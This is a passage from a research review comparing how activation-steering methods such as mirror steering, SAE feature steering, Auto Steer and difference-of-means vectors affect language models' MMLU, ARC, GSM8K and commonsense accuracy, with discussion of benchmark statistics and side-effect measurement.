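Mirror steering kept MMLU scores within about 3 points of the baseline for both traits, while steering to a target lowered them by 16 points when the trait was honesty. Herbster and colleagues attribute this loss to the position of neutral text along the honesty direction in Llama. Tokens from neutral prompts, including MMLU questions, lie near or below the boundary, so steering to a target treats them as dishonest and moves them a long way. The same method preserved the capabilities of their second model, Qwen3.6 27B, under honesty steering, which is consistent with this explanation.

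A commonsense question about revolving doors is also neutral text, so steering to a target might disturb Llama's commonsense reasoning too. Herbster and colleagues did not test this; their other capability tests measure the quality of chat replies. Before steering, an experimenter could gauge this risk by running commonsense questions through the model and counting the tokens that fall below the boundary.

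The methods differ in MMLU loss partly because they change honesty by different amounts. Mirror steering raised the honesty score to 62, while steering to a target raised it to 77, and a weaker intervention should lower MMLU less. It would be fairer to compare MMLU scores at equal honesty. For compassion, the trait scores are closer, at 71 and 75, and mirror steering lowers MMLU by only 0.1 points, so the evidence for mirror steering is stronger there.

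For each method, the researchers chose the settings that gave the highest trait score while the replies kept at least 90% of their normal coherence, which included qualities such as fluency, structure and grammar. Steering to a target met this standard, with a coherence score of 87 against the normal 95, but the model answered a fifth fewer MMLU questions correctly. Fluent replies are therefore poor evidence that a model has kept its knowledge.

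A side effect can also make the target behaviour hard to measure. In a version of the game *Among Us*, impostors have to lie to the rest of the crew. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's share of wins from 49% to 80% with mirror steering and to 95% with steering to a target. Herbster and colleagues attribute the increase to honesty, saying that neither method measurably reduces capability. Their MMLU result contradicts this for steering to a target, so some of the crew's extra wins may have come from impostors playing worse.

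### Context grounding with matched controls

Commonsense questions require knowledge from training, and a model that relies more on the text in its prompt might rely less on that knowledge. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, steered Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct towards following a passage that contradicts its memory. Their steering vector was the difference of means between cases in which the model followed the passage and cases in which it followed its memory, and they added it at the last token during generation.

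At α = 20, the model followed the passage on 56.9% of 137 questions, up from 46.7%. Steering added 14 questions and did not make the model stop following the passage on any. Random vectors of the same length gave a rate of 46.0%, so the effect depended on the vector's direction.

Gupta and Gupta also ran 1,000 questions each from ARC and MMLU. ARC accuracy fell from 75.4% to 75.2% and MMLU accuracy from 42.3% to 40.0%. They report that both changes were within about one standard error and that a matched random vector had comparable effects. If the small MMLU loss is real, it probably comes from the size of the intervention and not from context grounding in particular, but it would still mean lower accuracy for anyone using the vector.

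ARC's school science questions come without a passage, so the ARC result is some evidence that this amount of steering does not stop a model from using stored knowledge. The model's accuracy on questions from the main experiment, asked without their passages, also barely changed at strengths up to 25. It fell from 31.6% to 29.8% at a strength of 30 and to 28.2% at 40. Everyday inference might respond differently, and it would be easy to test this by running the same experiment on CommonsenseQA.

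The paper also identifies a scoring error that could affect any steered benchmark. Researchers sometimes score a model only on the questions it answers clearly, but steering can change which questions those are. Suppose an unsteered model follows the passage on 60 questions and its memory on 40. After steering, it follows the passage on 30 and its memory on 20, and gives no clear answer to the other 50. It now follows the passage half as often, but the passage's share of clear answers is still 60%. Gupta and Gupta avoid this error by fixing the set of questions before steering and dividing by all of them. In one of their experiments, the correction changed an estimated effect from −4.0 to −16.2 points.

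### Steering one token or all of them

Whether a steering method looks safe can depend on which token positions it changes. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) also steered models towards following a passage rather than their memory, but with SAE features. Their method, KPI, keeps only 8 to 15 features that seem central, while SPARE, the earlier method they compared it with, can steer more than 50 in a single layer. In the main experiments, both methods changed only the last token of the prompt.

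When the researchers applied the same interventions to every token, SPARE's MMLU accuracy collapsed:

| Model | Unsteered | SPARE, last token | SPARE, all tokens | KPI, last token | KPI, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 64.2% | 63.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4% | 64.3% | 30.1% | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.6% | 68.9% | 23.0% | 69.6% | 67.1% |

Guessing would give 25%. The models steered with SPARE were producing fragments of web addresses, so these scores reflect a general breakdown and are weak evidence of lost knowledge. KPI did much better, but steering all tokens with the features and strength chosen for another dataset lowered Gemma's accuracy to 60.1%.

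The software the researchers used for MMLU originally steered all tokens, and they changed it to match their main experiments. Otherwise, the benchmark would have tested a different intervention from the one they proposed.

Steering fewer tokens may reduce the damage, but it can also weaken the intended effect. Sauter and Schirmer found that steering only the last token of the prompt was much less effective than steering all of its tokens. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens that Llama generated, honesty reached 38 to 42, compared with 62 to 77 when they also steered the prompt.

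### Pretrained and fine-tuned models

Side effects may also depend on how the model was trained. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compares steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. This difference was not visible in aggregate scores.

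The paper suggests that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, meaning they vary mostly along a few directions. Different behaviours would then overlap more, so a vector for one would be more likely to affect another. This is a hypothesis, and the comparison concerns social bias, not reasoning. But the models steered in the studies of moral judgement, honesty and context grounding were all fine-tuned to follow instructions, so checking a pretrained version for side effects would not have been enough.

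### What MMLU can miss

MMLU covers 57 subjects, many of them taught at school or university, such as law and chemistry. Steering could damage this specialised knowledge more or less than the everyday knowledge that COPA requires.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that steering can lower a model's accuracy on other tasks even when its MMLU score barely changes. With last-token steering, SPARE lowered Gemma 2 9B's MMLU accuracy by at most 0.7 points, but it lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, from 62.6% to 53.0% with one group of settings and to 55.4% with the other. KPI also left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged, but Llama 3 8B lost up to 5.2 points on GSM8K. One possible reason is that GSM8K solutions are written in several steps, so an early disturbance can affect later steps.

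The researchers also tested questions on which the passage agreed with the model's memory. They chose questions that the unsteered models answered correctly, so the baselines were close to 100%. On one set, Gemma's accuracy fell to 76.8% with SPARE but only to 99.2% with KPI. SPARE therefore damaged the model's ability to answer straightforward questions about a passage, although its MMLU score barely fell.

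MMLU results can also overstate the risk to commonsense reasoning. Herbster and colleagues found MMLU the most sensitive of their three capability tests. If answer margins are narrower on MMLU's hard questions than on COPA, a 16-point loss on MMLU could accompany a much smaller loss on COPA.

A low baseline also makes damage from steering harder to detect. Qwen2.5 1.5B scores 42.3% on MMLU without steering, only about 17 points above guessing, so many of its correct answers may be lucky guesses that steering can replace with other lucky guesses. Damage is easier to detect on ARC, where the model scores 75.4%.

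### Chosen strengths and losses that go unnoticed

Most of these papers report side effects at steering strengths that the researchers chose partly because the side effects were acceptable. Gupta and Gupta call α = 20 the largest strength they tried that passed all their checks. One check set a limit of 0.1 on KL divergence, which measures how much steering changes the next-token probabilities. At α = 30, more answers followed the passage, but the KL divergence was 0.170. Zhang, Sun and colleagues sometimes avoided the strength that worked best on the main task because it did worse in side-effect tests.

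Choosing a strength this way makes sense for someone who wants to use the method. It shows that a tolerable setting exists, but the vector may be harmful at other strengths. The side-effect score is also slightly optimistic if researchers used the same questions to select the strength. Sauter and Schirmer's curves, which cover eleven strengths, are more informative because they show how quickly the losses grow.

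In the context-grounding experiment, MMLU accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Treating the steered and unsteered scores as independent gives a standard error of about 2.2 points and a 95% interval from a loss of 6.6 points to a gain of 2.0. On this analysis the loss is not statistically significant, but it could still be large enough to matter. A paired comparison could give a clearer answer, because the loss would reach two standard errors if steering changed no more than about 130 of the 1,000 answers.

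To show that steering does little harm, researchers need an equivalence test, which asks whether the data rule out a loss larger than some stated limit. Gupta and Gupta use such tests to compare training methods. The same approach could work for a commonsense benchmark, provided it has enough questions. Suppose steering changes one answer in ten, turning as many wrong as right. The standard error is then √(0.1/n), where n is the number of questions, and the smallest loss that a one-sided test at the 5% level can rule out is about 1.645 times as large:

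| Test | Questions | Smallest loss ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| COPA | 500 | 2.3 points |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 1.5 points |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.5 points |

Under these assumptions, ruling out a loss of one point takes about 2,700 questions. HellaSwag has faults, but it is large enough. An unchanged score on COPA would not rule out even a loss of two points.

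## Comparisons across many steering methods and behaviours

In the experiments of the previous section, steering lowered MMLU scores by 0 to 47 points. The studies used different models, target behaviours and ways of choosing the steering strength, any of which could explain the differences. Comparative studies reduce this uncertainty by testing many methods, or steering many behaviours, on the same models and questions. Some also include prompting and fine-tuning as baselines. Prompting is the more important baseline in practice because it is easier than steering, which is worth the extra effort only if it does something a prompt cannot.

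### How SteerScope scores side effects

The broadest comparison is SteerScope, a test suite that Yang and colleagues used to run 23 methods on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They steered the models towards concepts from a public list of SAE features. For each of 500 concepts, a language model wrote 72 pairs of replies, one that included the concept and one that avoided it. Most methods learned from these pairs. The methods range from the difference of means to trained interventions such as LoReFT, and the baselines are two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning.

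GPT-4o-mini rated from 0 to 2 how clearly each steered reply expressed the concept. Eleven more of the suite's 15 metrics measure side effects:

| Side effect | Test | Concepts | Items per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the instruction | AlpacaEval, rated 0 to 2 | 500 | 10 |
| Fluency | AlpacaEval, rated 0 to 2 | 500 | 10 |
| Academic knowledge | MMLU | 500 | 20 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, two options | 500 | 20 |
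| Social bias (two metrics) | BBQ | 500 | 20 in total |
| Language understanding | SuperGLUE, eight tasks | 50 | 160 |
| Mathematics | MATH, easiest level | 50 | 20 |
| Obeying precise instructions | IFEval | 50 | 20 |
| Answering harmful requests | JailbreakBench | 50 | 20 |
| Refusing harmless requests | JailbreakBench | 50 | 20 |

The other three metrics measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how many training examples a method needs, and how much its results depend on the choice of examples.

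The composite side-effect score averages the eleven losses. Each loss is the change for the worse divided by the range of its scale, which is 2 for the two ratings and 1 for everything else. If relevance falls from 1.9 to 1.5, MMLU accuracy falls from 70% to 64% and nothing else changes, the composite is (0.20 + 0.06) / 11, or about 0.02. Improvements count as negative losses, so a gain on one test can cancel a loss on another.

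The ratings are rough. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier check of the same judging prompts, in which GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated with people's scores at 0.58, about as closely as people's scores correlated with each other (0.57).

### Prompt Steering as the method to beat

In the Prompt Steering baseline, a language model writes a short instruction for each concept, and the experimenter puts it before the question. On both Gemma models, no activation method expressed the concepts more strongly than this prompt without causing larger composite side effects.

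Some methods had a stronger effect than the prompt, which has no strength setting to increase, so prompting is not better for every purpose. The most successful was A-PSR, which learns a direction and a token-by-token gate for every layer. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model. Its composite side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, meaning that eleven scores worsened by an average of 11% and 12% of their range.

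A smaller test on 50 concepts gives some idea of the differences between methods. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B on English instructions, all on scales from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Simple Prompt Steering | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
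| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| AUSteer | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Control with shuffled labels | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The choice of prompt makes a large difference. Simple Prompt Steering is a fixed sentence that tells the model to include the concept even if the result makes no sense. Its replies expressed the concept about as strongly as A-PSR's but lost more than twice as much relevance. If this had been the only prompt in the study, A-PSR would have looked like an improvement on prompting in this test, though with slightly less fluent replies.

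Methods that compute a direction without training generally had the worst trade-offs. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because training gives an intervention feedback on the text it produces, while averaging activations does not directly limit what else the resulting vector changes.

They also checked whether the result for Prompt Steering depended on weighting the eleven side effects equally. They drew a million random sets of weights and counted how often another method had both a stronger effect and smaller side effects. When all weightings were equally likely, no other method did so in 99.8% of draws on the 2B model and 99.9% on the 9B model. When the draws put most of the weight on a few side effects, these figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. Someone who cares about a single ability could therefore find an activation method that beats the prompt, and individual methods did beat it on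 particular capability tests.

### AUSteer's missing effect

In SteerScope, AUSteer had no more effect than the control with shuffled labels, but in experiments by Feng and colleagues, it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on COPA by 20 points.

The two results need not conflict. Rescaling a few activations may be enough to change a choice between two options, but bringing a new concept into a whole reply requires different words throughout. The settings also differed, since Yang and colleagues rescaled 10 activations for every concept, whereas Feng and colleagues tuned the number for each task. A method's position in SteerScope is therefore a poor predictor of whether it can raise commonsense accuracy.

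### Weak steering that raises a score

At low strengths, some methods improved scores on tasks unrelated to the concept. To find out why, Yang and colleagues reversed the steering directions and ran MMLU again on the 2B model. Some of the gains disappeared, and others turned into losses. They conclude that the gains came from an interaction between the concept and the tested ability, because if small disturbances helped in general, steering in either direction should have raised scores.

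Reversal rules out a general benefit, but the gain could still come from chance or letter bias. The suite tests up to 14 strengths per method, so some gains may be lucky, and a lucky gain is unlikely to reappear when the sign changes. Reversing a vector would also reverse any effect it has on the model's preference for a particular answer letter. Repeating the test on new questions with the options reordered would address both explanations.

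### Feature steering on Llama 8B and 70B

SteerScope's larger model has nine billion parameters. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger one, Llama 3.3 70B, along with Llama 3.1 8B. It compared prompting with steering by Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. Given a plain description such as "be funny", Auto Steer generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and chooses a new value for each feature.

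The researchers tried 14 descriptions on 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and had the models reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated the replies from 1 to 5 for the target behaviour and for coherence.

| Model | Measure | Unsteered | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| | Coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
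| | MMLU accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| | Coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| | MMLU accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 18 points on the small model and 12 on the large one, while a prompt did not lower it. Some of the drop may come from unreadable answers rather than wrong ones, because the researchers counted any reply without an answer tag as an error, and incoherent replies often lacked the tag.

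Accuracy losses varied greatly with the target. On the 8B model, accuracy stayed at about 61% when the target was a concise, diplomatic or persuasive style, but fell to 33% for emotional replies, 32% for humorous ones and 25% for educational ones. Sprejer and colleagues point out that academic questions already produce formal and analytical replies, so steering towards such styles changes little. Humour and emotion were almost absent from the unsteered replies, with ratings close to 1, and Auto Steer typically raised them to between 4 and 5. A larger change in the text probably needs a larger change in the activations, which could do more damage to accuracy. This accounts less well for the drop with the educational target, since an accessible explanation is fairly close to an ordinary answer to an exam question.

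Prompting for the same behaviours did not lower accuracy, so Sprejer and colleagues infer that most of the damage comes from the steering mechanism rather than the behaviour itself. But prompting also changed the behaviour much less, which would itself limit any harm to accuracy. On the 70B model, it raised the behaviour rating by 0.02 points, compared with 0.48 for Auto Steer. The combined method on the 8B model supports their inference better, because it produced both more of the target behaviour and more correct answers than Auto Steer alone.

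The study used only the tool's default strength. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker setting might have preserved more accuracy, and that the default may have been stronger for one model than for the other.

Coherence was only a rough guide to accuracy. Replies rated least coherent were right 30% to 35% of the time, and those rated most coherent 70% to 90%, but the correlation across individual replies was about 0.3 on both models. Counting replies without an answer tag as errors probably accounts for part of that correlation.

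### Side effects among 67 behaviours

Neither comparison shows which other behaviours change when a model becomes funnier or more concise. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured these side effects for 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, empathy, use of analogies and refusal of risky requests. They built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the 67 vectors reliably changed the intended behaviour.

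To measure the effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B, the researchers did the following:

1. Find the widest range of strengths at which the text stays readable, meaning that perplexity rises by no more than 20% and the text does not become repetitive.
2. Steer towards A at five strengths in that range on 96 prompts, such as "Book me a flight", and generate four replies each time.
3. Have another language model, Gemma 4 31B, rate every reply for B, usually from 1 to 4.
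4. For each prompt, fit a line to the ratings, and average the slopes.
5. Multiply the average slope by the width of the range.

If the fitted rating for B rises from 2.0 at one end of the range to 2.5 at the other, the effect is +0.5. Repeating this for every pair gives a matrix with one row per steered behaviour and one column per rated behaviour.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In a small control experiment, random directions changed ratings by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects depend on which direction is used and not just on disturbing the model.

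About 64% of the variation in the matrix followed a single pattern. Vectors that made replies more elaborate also tended to increase initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, and to reduce brevity. Reply length alone accounted for at most 19% of the effects.

### Effects that differ by direction

The effects of two behaviours on each other can have opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs.

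This limits a common safety check, in which researchers compare two steering vectors by their cosine similarity. The cosine of A with B is the same as that of B with A, so it cannot predict when A's effect on B is the opposite of B's effect on A. In Ong and colleagues' data, cosine and its variants explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects for behaviours left out of the fit. A low cosine with the refusal direction did not indicate that a vector would leave refusal unchanged.

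Their own forecast uses only unsteered text. They fit a matrix W that predicts a later layer's activations from those at the steered layer, and a linear probe r that predicts the rating for each behaviour from the later activations. The forecast effect of adding vector v is

(Wv) · r

If Wv = (2, −1) and r = (1, 3), their dot product is 2 − 3 = −1, which predicts that steering will suppress the behaviour. The prediction can differ between the two directions because the calculation uses a behaviour's vector and its probe in different ways.

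For behaviours left out of the data, the forecast rankings of side effects correlated with the measured rankings at 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. The measurements are reliable enough to allow correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9, so most of the pattern remains unpredicted. Among the tenth of effects it ranked largest, the forecast got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 50% to 58%. Cosine similarity was right in 66% to 75% of cases in its own top tenth, and the difference from the forecast was not significant on any model. Unlike cosine similarity, the forecast can also make predictions for behaviours without a working vector.

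The size of an effect depended mostly on which behaviour was rated. Some behaviours change under almost any steering, and a list of these was better than the forecast at identifying the largest side effects.

The judge rates whether a reply displays each of the 67 behaviours, which include checking one's own work and weighing alternative explanations, but not whether the answer is right. A model can display more checking and still choose the wrong cause of a broken toe. Human ratings also give the judge's scores only limited support. One of the researchers rated replies for 15 behaviours without seeing those scores, and agreement with the judge met the standard set in advance for only four.

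### Does steering generally harm reasoning?

Auto Steer's losses suggest that it does. The results in Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, suggest that it often does not. They used five methods to make Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B more willing to answer harmful requests, less prone to hallucination or less biased, and then tested everything else. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

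√(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Average entanglement for reasoning, measured with ARC and GPQA, stayed below 2% whichever behaviour was steered. Social behaviours such as sycophancy changed much more, and in Llama, entanglement in the most affected area exceeded 10%.

An average below 2% can still include a noticeable loss. If ARC accuracy does not change and GPQA accuracy falls by 2.7 points, the formula gives 1.9%. Squaring also removes the sign, so the figure does not distinguish gains from losses. Still, such a low average is hard to reconcile with the claim that steering generally lowers reasoning accuracy by 10 or 20 points.

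Steering strength is one likely reason for the disagreement. Siu and colleagues screened settings with a limit on KL divergence, whereas Sprejer and colleagues used a commercial tool's default. In SteerScope, side effects generally grew as the intended effect got stronger, and some of the weakest interventions had no side effects or even improved scores. FaithSteer-BENCH, a benchmark that Ding and colleagues published in March 2026, also tests whether steered models keep their capabilities and whether steering still works when conditions change. But Yang and colleagues note that it evaluates each method at a single calibrated strength, so it cannot show where the losses begin.

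Methods also differ in how well they work, but no ranking holds across all behaviours and models. Siu and colleagues divided each method's effectiveness by its entanglement. LAT, which adds directions at a series of layers, had the best ratio for reducing bias on Gemma and Qwen, but it was ineffective or counterproductive for harmfulness on Gemma and Llama. The two methods that did best on harmfulness overall remove or reset a direction instead of adding one.

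With Auto Steer on a single model, MMLU accuracy differed by more than 30 points between the educational and concise target styles. A study of one target behaviour therefore cannot establish how much damage its steering method does in general.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Llama 70B lost fewer points than Llama 8B under Auto Steer, but the default strengths may not have been equivalent. A-PSR had nearly the same composite side effects on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For methods that steer a single layer, comparing these two models also changes the relative depth of steering, since layer 20 is 77% of the way through the 2B model and 48% through the 9B. Ong and colleagues found significant side effects in 33% of pairs for Gemma 3 4B and 49% for the 12B model. Steering may reduce larger models' scores less on knowledge tests, but these results do not show that larger models are less prone to side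 effects in general.

Scoring probably matters too. SteerScope compares the logits of the candidate answers on MMLU, while the models in Auto Steer had to write out their reasoning and then mark an answer. A claim about how much steering harms reasoning needs to specify the method, strength, target and scoring.

### From broad composites to commonsense questions

Commonsense reasoning is only a small part of these comparisons. SteeringSafety's commonsense morality test consists of ethical dilemmas and counts the moral choice as correct. Steering towards harmful replies lowered scores on this test severely in Llama and hardly at all in Qwen, while average reasoning scores stayed stable. Like the ETHICS results in the previous section, these results are not evidence about everyday inference.

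SteerScope comes closer, because COPA is one of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE. The others include BoolQ, Winograd-style pronoun puzzles, and tests of reading and word meaning. Yang and colleagues report only the average of the eight tasks, and only for 50 of the 500 concepts. If steering lowered COPA accuracy by 16 points and changed nothing else, the SuperGLUE average would fall by 2 points and the composite would rise by less than 0.002. Steering could therefore seriously impair causal common sense while the composite score remained excellent.

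The data for a separate COPA result already exist. Twenty questions for each of 50 concepts give 1,000 answers per method and strength. Under the assumptions used for COPA in the previous section, that would be enough to rule out an average loss of about 1.6 points. The smallest loss that could actually be ruled out would be somewhat larger, because answers under the same vector, or to the same question repeated for several concepts, are not fully independent.

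Results on other abilities are an uncertain guide to results on commonsense reasoning. When Yang and colleagues ranked the methods by each side effect separately, the rankings agreed fairly well on Gemma 2 9B but much less on the 2B model. They suspect that the 2B model does so poorly on some tests that further damage barely shows in its scores. A method that preserves MMLU accuracy in a 2B model may therefore still do badly on COPA. The only model in these four studies with more than 12 billion parameters, Llama 70B, was not tested on commonsense reasoning.

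Side effects can also grow on inputs that differ from those used to choose the steering strength. Yang and colleagues chose the strength on English instructions, then tested the same setting in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With the difference-of-means vector on Gemma 2 2B, the gain in concept expression stayed at 0.31, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61. Of the 13 methods that worked well enough to compare on that model, 11 lost more relevance in the new languages. A two-option question about a broken toe also differs from an open-ended instruction, though in format rather than language, so a strength that looks harmless in ordinary conversation still needs testing on commonsense questions.
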